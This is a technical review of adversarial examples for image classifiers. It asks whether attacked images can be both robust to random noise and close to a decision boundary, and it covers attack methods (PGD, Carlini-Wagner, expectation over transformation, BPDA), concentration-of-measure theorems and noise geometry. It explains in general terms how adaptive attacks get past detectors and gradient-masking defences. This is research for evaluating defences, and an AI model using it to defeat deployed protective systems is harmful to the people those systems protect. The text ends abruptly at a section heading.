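# Can an adversarial image be robust to random noise and still lie close to a decision boundary? Adaptive attacks and the limits of failed searches

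## Decision boundaries, random noise and the question in dispute

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "turtle" or "rifle". An adversarial example, or adversarial image, is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers have known about such images in neural networks and looked for defences against them since 2013. One kind of defence, a detector, leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to reject altered images.

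A tiny change in the right direction is enough to switch the label of a natural image, meaning an unmodified image from the data, but much larger random noise rarely switches it. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, conjectured that attackers would find it hard to make adversarial images with both properties, and built a detector on that conjecture.

### Pixels, labels and boundaries

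A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers, three per pixel, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Geometrically it is a single point $x$ in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The classifier turns that point into one score per class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$, and they can take any value. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

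$$h(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

A classifier gives every point a label, which divides the space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where regions with different labels meet. At such a point, two classes tie for the highest logit.

L2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. An image's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted label, measured in L2 unless stated otherwise. For a large network this is usually too hard to compute exactly, but any change that switches the label gives an upper limit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural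 Networks*, found such changes for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, with an average L2 size of 0.32. Spread evenly over an image's 268,203 values, that is about 0.0006 per value, less than a sixth of the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image file can record.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within distance $\epsilon$ of the natural image $x$, written $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$. Without a limit on distance, the attacker could simply swap in a different picture.

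The budget limits how far the adversarial image can be from the natural image, while the distance to the boundary is measured from the adversarial image itself. An attacker can use the budget to move deep into the region of the wrong class or can stop just after crossing into it, so adversarial images made under the same budget can lie at different distances from the boundary.

### How attacks find adversarial images

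Most attacks use the gradient, which tells the attacker how a small change to each pixel value would affect some loss, a number that measures how far the classifier is from the output the attacker wants to avoid or to reach. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats one step many times:

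$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss on the true label $y$. The step moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises that loss, and $\Pi$ then projects the result back into the budget. This is the L∞ version, and the L2 version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest change that works. For a wrong label $t$ that the attacker has picked, it minimises

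$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

over changes $\delta$. The second term is the margin loss. It is positive while some other class still beats $t$, and it falls as $t$ takes the lead, but it stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack finds a suitable value by binary search. With $\kappa = 0$ the search settles for an image that only just gets the wrong label. A large $\kappa$ produces a high-confidence adversarial example, one that gets the wrong label by a wide margin. That costs more distortion. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, ran both versions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. Going from $\kappa = 0$ to $\kappa = 40$ raised the average change from 0.82 to 2.86 (root-mean-square, with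 pixel values from 0 to 255).

Neither attack, as described so far, accounts for noise. An attacker who wants the wrong label to persist under noise can optimise the average loss over many noisy copies of the image. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws some random noise vectors, computes a gradient for each noisy copy and follows the mean. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, for random transformations in general in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They took 1,000 ImageNet images, chose a wrong label for each at random, and optimised over a mix of rescaling, rotation, shifts in position and brightness, and Gaussian noise. The classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time on average, across 1,000 new random transformations per image.

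Some defences include a step that has no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get past such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real step when computing the classifier's output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Compression changes an image only slightly, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the image were unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong and the attack may need more iterations, but they tend to be good enough if the approximation is close.

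The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the method. A white-box attacker knows the defence and the classifier, including its weights, while a gray-box attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a study of ten detectors, instead uses the terms "perfect-knowledge" and "zero-knowledge" adversary, respectively.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack against a particular defence, after that defence has been fully specified and with full knowledge of how it works. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. Someone who runs PGD with default settings against a new detector has used none of the relevant knowledge, and Carlini and colleagues consider such tests "of very limited utility".

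### Near or far, robust or fragile

An image is noise-robust if adding random Gaussian noise of a stated size leaves its predicted label unchanged, or its predicted probabilities nearly unchanged. The noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Yu and colleagues report that ResNet-101, a common ImageNet classifier, tolerates $\sigma = 0.1$. On a 299-by-299 colour image, such noise has an L2 length of roughly $0.1 \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 52$, about 160 times the 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed. The two figures come from different networks, so the ratio is only indicative.

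An image can be robust to random noise and still lie close to a decision boundary, because distance to the boundary is measured in the direction where the boundary is nearest, and random noise almost never points that way. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the boundary is relatively far from a typical image along most random directions. A theoretical analysis, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), concludes that in high dimensions a classifier can be robust to random noise even at points very close to its boundary.

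So an image can be near the boundary without being fragile under noise, and vice versa. "Near" and "far" in the table are relative to natural images on the same network.

| | Noise-robust | Noise-fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the boundary** | Natural images; adversarial images here are the disputed case | Minimal-perturbation adversarial images (CW with κ = 0) |
| **Far from the boundary** | High-confidence adversarial images (CW with large κ) | Not at issue |

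Minimal-perturbation images are fragile because they lie just outside the region of the correct class. When He and colleagues took small steps away from such images, nearly every direction led back to the original label. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) made the related conjecture that common attacks find changes that are not robust to noise, and they built a different detector on it.

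High-confidence adversarial images keep their wrong label under noise, but they sit deeper inside the wrong region than a natural image usually sits inside its own. Whether PGD produces such images depends on the loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that PGD run in the usual way produces images with abnormally high confidence. When Yu and colleagues ran PGD with a loss that ignored noise and did not push confidence above the natural image's level, the images ended up very near the boundary and were fragile under noise.

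The bottom right cell would hold images that are fairly far from any decision boundary but that random noise often pushes across one anyway. Such images, which no one's conjecture depends on, would need a boundary that curves around them and meets a large share of random directions.

Natural images tend to fall where the table places them, but this varies with the data. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that their classifier tolerated noise of only $\sigma = 0.01$. They argue that natural images in this dataset also lie comparatively farther from the boundary, because the images have far fewer dimensions.

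### The question in its two forms

On ordinary networks, an attacker can easily make an adversarial image that is robust to noise if its distance to the boundary does not matter. The 96.4% result above shows that wrong labels can persist under noise and many other changes, although that experiment did not measure how far the images lay from a boundary. Yu and colleagues also made noise-robust adversarial images, by adding a noise-averaged term to the attacker's loss, and those images did move away from the boundary.

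The word "ordinary" matters here because adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, makes high-confidence images harder to get. In the experiments of He and colleagues, CW with $\kappa = 40$ succeeded on every image for normally trained networks. After adversarial training, it succeeded on 73% of CIFAR-10 images and 28% of images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

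The disputed question is whether an adversarial image can be robust to random noise and also lie as near to the decision boundary as natural images do. In 2018, He and colleagues left open whether a more sophisticated attack could find adversarial images whose surroundings look like those of natural ones. In 2019, Yu and colleagues wrote that the combination of noise-robustness and proximity to the boundary is "difficult to imitate even for an adaptive, white-box adversary". Their detector tests for each property and rejects any image that fails either test. This report calls an adversarial image that passes both tests a counterexample. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported an attack that produces such images.

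### Three claims about counterexamples

Before that attack, someone who searched for counterexamples and found none could have concluded that none exist, that they are rare, or that known attacks do not find them. People often confuse these conclusions, which require very different evidence.

The claim that no counterexample exists covers every point within the budget. For a fixed network, budget, noise size and pair of test thresholds, it means that no image within the budget of any natural image gets a wrong label and passes both tests. Failed attempts can't prove this, however many there are, because they check only some of the points, whereas a single counterexample would refute it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Carlini and Wagner similarly point out that a successful attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, while a lower bound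 requires a proof.

Calling counterexamples rare might mean that they fill a tiny share of the space around each image, or that few natural images have one within the budget. The first kind of rarity is weak protection. Random noise almost never hits an ordinary adversarial example, but following the gradient often finds one in a few steps. Random sampling is also a poor way to tell "rare" from "never". Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials of such a system have just under a 0.1% chance of finding any failures.

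The claim that known attacks find no counterexamples is at least as much about the attacks as about the images. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got very similar loss values every time. They took this as a sign that much better solutions are hard to find with gradients, but added that this "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima". A search can also fail because the defence spoils the gradients. Carlini and colleagues note that the attack then stops working even though the space of adversarial changes has not shrunk. The attack itself may also be poor. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that the tests researchers use to compare attacks often have methodological flaws.

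If no counterexample exists, the other two claims follow trivially, but neither of them implies that no counterexample exists. Yu and colleagues make claims of different strengths. Their phrase "difficult to imitate" is about what attackers can manage, and they say they do not consider their method impervious to white-box attacks. But they also call the two criteria "mutually exclusive", which cannot be literally true of all images, since natural images satisfy both. They explain that optimising for one criterion makes the other worse, which is a trade-off for the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues read the detector as resting on the strongest claim, that no inputs with both properties exist. A single counterexample is enough to refute that claim, but the claim about difficulty also depends on how often an attack succeeds and how much work it takes.

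## Why natural images are said to lie close to a boundary in high dimensions

An attacker can imitate the closeness of natural images to a decision boundary only if natural images are close to one. They are on ordinary networks, where Carlini and Wagner needed only tiny changes to get ImageNet images misclassified. Some researchers have argued that this closeness has little to do with neural networks and follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where almost every point of a sizeable region lies near the region's edge. If they are right, every classifier has a boundary close to natural images, and a detector can rely on that closeness whatever network it protects. Otherwise, closeness depends on the network, and different training could remove it.

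### Why a large region is nearly all edge

According to the oldest isoperimetric inequality, the disc has the shortest perimeter of all shapes in the plane with the same area. Equivalently, the disc gains the least area when a thin border of width $\epsilon$ is added around each shape. A shape together with its border is its $\epsilon$-expansion, the set of all points within distance $\epsilon$ of the shape. Isoperimetric inequalities give a minimum for how much a set must grow when it expands, and the slowest-growing set depends on the space. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that for Gaussian random points this set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut.

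Adding a thin border to a region enlarges it only slightly in the plane, but in high dimensions the border can take in almost all the remaining space. The unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in $n$ dimensions, shows why. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so for a random point each square averages $1/n$ and a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. On a globe, where $n = 3$, that is 0.58, and random points turn up at every latitude. For $n = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it is 0.018. If one coordinate is height above the equator, almost the whole sphere lies within a few hundredths of the equator. The same holds for every equator, because height can be measured along any axis.

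Now suppose a classifier labels the northern half of the sphere "cat" and the southern half "dog". How far is a random cat from the nearest dog? Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a known bound. The points farther than $\epsilon$ from a half sphere, measured along the surface, make up at most this share of the sphere:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

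With $n = 3{,}072$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is 1.3% of the sphere, or 2.7% of the cats. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is about one point in seven million. Two random points on this sphere are about 1.57 apart, so nearly every cat can become a dog by moving 0.05, or 3% of that distance. On a globe, only 5% of the northern hemisphere lies within 0.05 of the equator.

Making the boundary wavy or splitting a class into scattered patches would only bring the labels closer together. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, if a set covers at least half of the sphere, the share of the sphere within any given distance of that set is at least as large as it would be for a half sphere.

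The general argument relies on concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the space lies within a short distance of any set that isn't too small. For any classifier, if one label covers at most half of the sphere, the other labels together cover at least half, so their $\epsilon$-expansion covers everything except a tiny remainder. Any point in the first label's region that is farther than $\epsilon$ from every other label must lie in that remainder. So if the region is much larger than the remainder, most of its points are close to the boundary.

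The argument uses only one fact about the classifier, how much volume each label covers. But it assumes that every point on the sphere is equally likely, which is not true of photographs.

### The theorem for bounded densities

Shafahi and colleagues deal with this by giving each class a probability density, which may be higher in some places than in others but must have a maximum. Their result for images places them in the cube $[0,1]^n$, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Let $U_c$ be the maximum density of class $c$, on a scale where uniformly random images have density 1. Suppose the classifier gives label $c$ to at most half of the cube. Then, for a random image from class $c$, the probability is at least

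$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

that the classifier already gets the image wrong or that a differently labelled point lies within L2 distance $\epsilon$. The theorem covers any classifier that gives every point of the cube a label, whether or not it is a neural network.

For uniformly random images, $U_c = 1$, so setting $\epsilon = 1$ gives a probability of 99.97% in any number of dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, two uniformly random images are typically about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 1 is short.

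The formula's result depends heavily on $U_c$, though, and modest restrictions on the images make $U_c$ enormous. If a class's images are random except that every pixel value stays in the lower half of its range, the density doubles once for each dimension, so $U_c = 2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. The formula then gives a positive probability only when $\epsilon$ exceeds roughly 18.4, which is most of the distance to a typical random image. Real classes are probably far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The theorem is still true for them, but it no longer implies that the boundary is close.

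Shafahi and colleagues note that if images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, the density is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. They suggest thickening the surface by adding a little noise to every pixel, then applying the theorem to the noisy images. If the noise is small, however, the density stays very high, so the guarantee is weak. The bound is also weak for L∞ attacks on the cube. At the common perturbation limit of 8/255, the expression above is negative even for uniformly random images.

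They also describe another way around the argument about volumes. A classifier that can answer "don't know", such as one with a detector that rejects inputs, need not assign a class to most of the cube, so the argument fails. An attacker can still push natural images into the "don't know" region, which spoils the classifier's usefulness without producing a wrong label.

Shafahi and colleagues also show that adding dimensions does not by itself bring the boundary closer. They enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. This multiplies all L2 distances between digits by $b$, and they prove that the distance at which every classifier becomes vulnerable grows by the same factor, so it stays the same relative to the size of the images. In their experiments, networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than networks for MNIST digits enlarged to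 56 by 56 pixels, although the images have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). They attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10 images being more spread out. That is plausible, but they did not measure $U_c$ for either dataset, and the comparison covers only the networks they tested.

### The theorem for smooth generators

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume something about how images are generated rather than about their density. They suppose that a generator $g$ turns a latent vector of $d$ independent Gaussian random numbers into an image. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change to the latent vector changes the image only slightly. In the simplest version, the distance between two images is at most $L$ times the distance between their latent vectors.

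Any classifier of images then also divides up the latent vectors, according to the label of the image that each one produces. Latent vectors are Gaussian, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them, and most have a differently labelled vector a short step away. Smoothness turns that short step into a small change to the image. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, then

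$$P\big(r(x) \le \eta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

where $r(x)$ is the distance from a generated image $x$ to the nearest generated image with a different label. For $\eta = 2L$ the right-hand side is 0.83. Whether $2L$ is small depends on the generator. After rescaling, the typical length of an image (its L2 distance from an all-zero image) is at least $\sqrt{d-1}$. With $L = 1$ and 100 latent numbers, 83% of images have a differently labelled neighbour within about 20% of that length. With 10,000 latent numbers the figure is 2%.

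This theorem puts an upper limit on the distance to a change of predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was right, and it also applies to every classifier. The neighbour it guarantees is an image the generator could produce. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes may find something closer, and for ordinary networks usually does. Fawzi and colleagues show that this extra closeness is avoidable in principle by turning any classifier into a second one that replaces each input with the nearest generated image before labelling it. The second classifier's distance to the boundary under arbitrary changes is at least half the original classifier's distance when only generated images are allowed.

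They also point out that if human vision really does withstand small changes, the theorem implies that a smooth generator with many latent dimensions cannot correctly describe natural images. So either every classifier is vulnerable to small changes, or natural images need a different model.

### How concentrated real image data are

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to find out from the datasets themselves in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of images wrong. Its errors fill some region of image space, and an attacker succeeds on every image within $\epsilon$ of that region. The most robust classifier with that error rate would place its error region so that as few other images as possible are within $\epsilon$ of it. If nearly all images are within $\epsilon$ of the region even with the best placement, no classifier with that error rate can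 be robust.

This kind of limit depends on the classifier making some errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates such results from those in which adversarial examples follow from the geometry of the problem alone. It counts an altered image as adversarial only if the classifier mislabels it. When the perturbation budget is too small to change what an image shows, an altered version of a correctly labelled image is adversarial exactly when it lies across the decision boundary from the original.

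Nobody can try every error region, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched among simple ones: unions of balls for L2 changes, and the space outside a union of boxes for L∞ changes. Finding a region that expands slowly shows that, apart from sampling error, concentration does not force every error region of that size to expand faster. On CIFAR-10, they found a region that contained 5.14% of the test images, and expanding it by an L2 distance of 0.49 raised that share to only 5.83%.

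They also compared their L∞ regions with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks at similar error rates. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, concentration allowed an attack success rate as low as 8.28%, and attacks on the real network succeeded 10.70% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 29.21% and 52.96%. The MNIST network was therefore close to the estimated limit, but concentration left much of the CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability unexplained.

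Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, looked for error regions bounded by a single flat cut and found much slower growth. On artificial Gaussian data, their method gave 84.18%, close to the theoretical value of 84.13%. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, their region grew from 5.22% of images to 6.28%, while the best region of comparable initial size found by Mahloujifar and colleagues grew to 18.13%. They concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

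That conclusion fits the numbers, but it relies on a hypothetical classifier that is correct everywhere except inside one half-space, and no one has shown that a learning algorithm could produce it. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that these estimates ignore labels. In their example of two Gaussian clusters, one per class, the best error region lies on the far side of one cluster, away from the boundary between the classes, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous images. Zhang and Evans therefore required the error region to contain images on which human annotators disagreed, and the estimated limits on robustness became much stricter. Some of the room for improvement that Prescott and colleagues found may therefore be unattainable, though for a reason other than concentration.

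Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approach the matter from the other side and ask what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They prove that if some classifier withstands L2 changes of size $\epsilon$ on most images, then at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-n\epsilon}$. (They use "concentrated" for data squeezed into a small volume like this. Concentration of measure is nearly the opposite condition, since it bites when data are spread out.)

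A robust classifier exists if each class has its own region and the regions are mostly more than $2\epsilon$ apart. It gives each region's label to everything within $\epsilon$ of that region. Small volume alone does not guarantee that such a classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region.

One of Shafahi and colleagues' examples shows how their bound can fail even in high dimensions. Class 1 lies on a sphere, within distance 0.1 of a fixed point $P$, and its density rises so steeply towards $P$ that the distance from $P$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from $P$ separates the two classes. Only a tenth of class 1 lies within 0.01 of the cut, and almost all of class 2 is far away, near the equator relative to $P$. The theorem does not apply because it assumes bounded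 densities, and the density of class 1 is unbounded.

Pal and colleagues take the robustness of human vision as evidence that natural images occupy such a small volume. Their theorems do not give a method for finding the robust classifier, and finding it may be computationally hard.

### What trained and untrained networks add

In Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, the distances from the same images to the boundary differ too much between networks for closeness to come entirely from the data. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of images have a boundary, as a share of a typical image's length. The first row is the theoretical maximum for any classifier, which Fawzi and colleagues calculated using a trained generator with 100 latent numbers as a stand-in for the real data.

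| CIFAR-10 classifier | Error rate | Distance to a generated image with another label | Distance under arbitrary changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier (upper limit) | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The ordinary Wide ResNet's boundary is 500 times closer than the theorem requires. When arbitrary changes are allowed, adversarial training moves the boundary ten times farther away, which is still 50 times closer than required, and the network makes many more errors. When the changed image must be one the generator can produce, the distance rises by only about 40%. Adversarial training therefore mainly increases the distance to odd images that the generator would not produce. The theoretical limit may be loose, and attacks can overestimate real distances. But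 Zhang and Evans count adversarial training among the few defences that adaptive attacks have not broken, so the tenfold difference is unlikely to come only from weak attacks.

An image's distance to the boundary also changes as a network trains. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this distance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They used DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the boundary of that linear version and repeats until the label changes. The boundary was very close to the images before training began. It moved away during the first pass through the data, then moved closer again, even late in training when error rates were already low. Adversarial training greatly reduced this later movement towards the images. Training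 and test images had about the same average distance, which is evidence against simple overfitting as the cause. The images stayed the same throughout, so the change in distance must come from the classifier.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) also proves closeness before training. It fixes a single input, with no assumption about where it came from, and draws the network's weights at random. With high probability, a small change to the input flips the sign of the network's output. The proof again uses isoperimetry, this time on the set of all rotations. Rotating the input doesn't change the statistical behavior of a first layer with random weights, so the fixed input can be treated as a randomly rotated one, and a small rotation is enough to reach the other sign. The random weights replace the random images used in the proof by Shafahi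 and colleagues.

Daniely's bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d-2}$, where $d$ is the number of channels at each position of the input. A fully connected network can treat a whole CIFAR-10 image as one position with 3,072 channels. If its activation functions are suitable, the theorem gives a 98% chance of a sign change within about 22% of the image's length. A convolutional network that reads an ordinary colour image has only three channels per position, which makes the bound useless. The theorem shows that closeness to a boundary doesn't have to come from the data, but it doesn't explain the distances in ordinary photo classifiers.

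Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different degrees of robustness. For each class, they sampled the region of inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, starting from uniformly random noise and following the gradient until they reached the region. They then estimated the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially. For a standard network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while photographs of one class varied in about 10. They call this mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

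A simple model shows why dimension would affect distance. Replace the region with a randomly placed ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions in a $D$-dimensional cube, with effective radius $R$. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2$$

Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance, because 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and the chosen radii, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

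The real networks followed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions on average. The squared distance from random noise to a region was around 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly smaller and varied with the network in the same way.

These are distances to places where the network is confident of one particular class, so the nearest boundary is usually closer. The estimate of dimension also depends on distance. If a region lies close to every starting point, the samples barely move and remain almost pure noise, which looks nearly full-dimensional whatever the region's shape. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the sampling method. The differences in distance between networks don't depend on how the correlation is explained, and they are large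 given that the networks all classify the same dataset.

### Data or classifier?

The data and the classifier both contribute, but the classifier seems to matter more for the photographs and networks in these studies. The data limit how far away a boundary can be. That limit varies between datasets, and the best networks may already be near it on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, estimates by Fawzi and colleagues and by Prescott and colleagues both put the limit well above the distances that networks achieve. How far a network falls short of the limit depends on how it was trained.

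Natural images therefore do not lie close to the boundary of every classifier, in any useful sense of "close". A classifier that gives every image the same label has no boundary, and adversarial training produces more useful classifiers whose boundaries lie farther from natural images. The theorems that cover every classifier rely on assumptions about images under which "close" can still mean a large change.

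Even where their assumptions hold, these theorems describe images drawn at random from a distribution, not images chosen by an attacker. An attack that maximises confidence tends to move towards the few points deep inside a region, which random sampling would almost never hit. The theorems can therefore explain why a typical image is near a boundary, but they don't determine whether an adversarial image is.

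## What robustness to noise implies about distance

If a decision boundary is flat, an image can easily lie close to it and still withstand random noise. Yu and colleagues call it "almost paradoxical" that natural images do both. The same geometry predicts that adversarial images can do both too, and it shows how a boundary would have to differ from a flat one to rule such images out.

### Noise against a flat boundary

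Suppose that the boundary near some image is a flat cut through image space, at L2 distance $r$. Any noise vector splits into a part that points straight at the boundary and a part that runs parallel to it. The parallel part brings the image no closer to the boundary, however long it is. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the part that points at the boundary is a single normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of pixels. The label flips when that number exceeds $r$. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $t$, then

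$$P(\text{flip}) = 1 - \Phi(r/\sigma)$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has $d = 150{,}528$ values. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d} \approx 38.8$, which barely varies between draws. If the distance to the boundary is $r = 0.3$, the noise vector is about 129 times longer than that distance. But $r/\sigma$ is 3, so only 0.13% of noisy copies get a different label.

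The result seems paradoxical if $r$ is compared with the length of the whole noise vector, but the flip rate depends on how $r$ compares with $\sigma$. An image at distance 0.3 is close to the boundary relative to the length of the noise vector, but far from it relative to $\sigma$. If $r$ were 0.03, 38% of noisy copies would flip. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) makes the same point with a constructed example in which the typical distance to a linear boundary shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. The gap between random and adversarial changes then disappears, so it must depend on images staying some distance from the boundary.

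That paper also finds that the number of random samples needed to expect one misclassification grows exponentially with dimension. The flat-boundary formula gives similar growth if the total length of the noise stays fixed at $\ell$ while $d$ increases. Then $\sigma = \ell/\sqrt{d}$, and the flip rate falls roughly like $e^{-d r^2/(2\ell^2)}$.

### Random directions and real networks

An image at distance $r$ from a flat boundary must typically travel about $r\sqrt{d}$ in a random direction to reach it, because only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of that direction's length points at the boundary. For $r = 0.3$ that is 116, three times the length of the noise vector above. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial changes by a factor proportional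 to $\sqrt{d}$. *Robustness of classifiers* extended the result to boundaries that bend only slightly.

The distance to the boundary is typically about $r\sqrt{d}$, but it varies with direction. Some directions run almost parallel to the boundary, and about one in ten reaches it only at a distance of $8r\sqrt{d}$ or more. *Robustness of classifiers* therefore gives wide bounds for a single direction. With 90% probability, the distance to a flat boundary between two classes is between 0.31 and 33 times $r\sqrt{d}$.

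The bounds become much tighter when the attacker may search a random subspace of $m$ dimensions instead of a single line. The smallest change within the subspace that switches the label is then about $r\sqrt{d/m}$ in size. The paper tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks with ImageNet. For subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions, the average over 1,000 images was always within 10% of the prediction. So an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs only about ten times the minimal change. But 1% of an ImageNet image's dimensions is about 1,500, so these measurements don't directly test what a single noise vector does.

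The flat-boundary formula also works in reverse. If the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of noisy copies wrong, a flat boundary must lie at distance

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the boundary at 0.23. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares this prediction with real networks. For each test image, it takes the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies become errors, then uses PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

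An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It was more robust to small adversarial changes than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. The paper attributes this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

High accuracy on natural images does not guarantee robustness to noise either. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier built from two models. The first is an ordinary network that labels 92.0% of test images correctly, and 87.3% after a random whole number between −8 and 8 is added to every pixel value (on the 0–255 scale). The second is a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is. With a suitable threshold, it classes 175 of 10,000 natural test images as improbable, but 9,874 of 10,000 noisy ones. The combined classifier returns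 the ordinary network's label for probable images and a random label for improbable ones. The paper calculates that this classifier gets about 90.6% of natural images right but only 11.0% of noisy ones, little better than guessing.

Robustness to noise therefore depends on the classifier, as closeness to the boundary does, and is not ensured by the dataset. Song and colleagues suggest that it comes from an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some functions over others, that many neural networks share.

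### The mirror point

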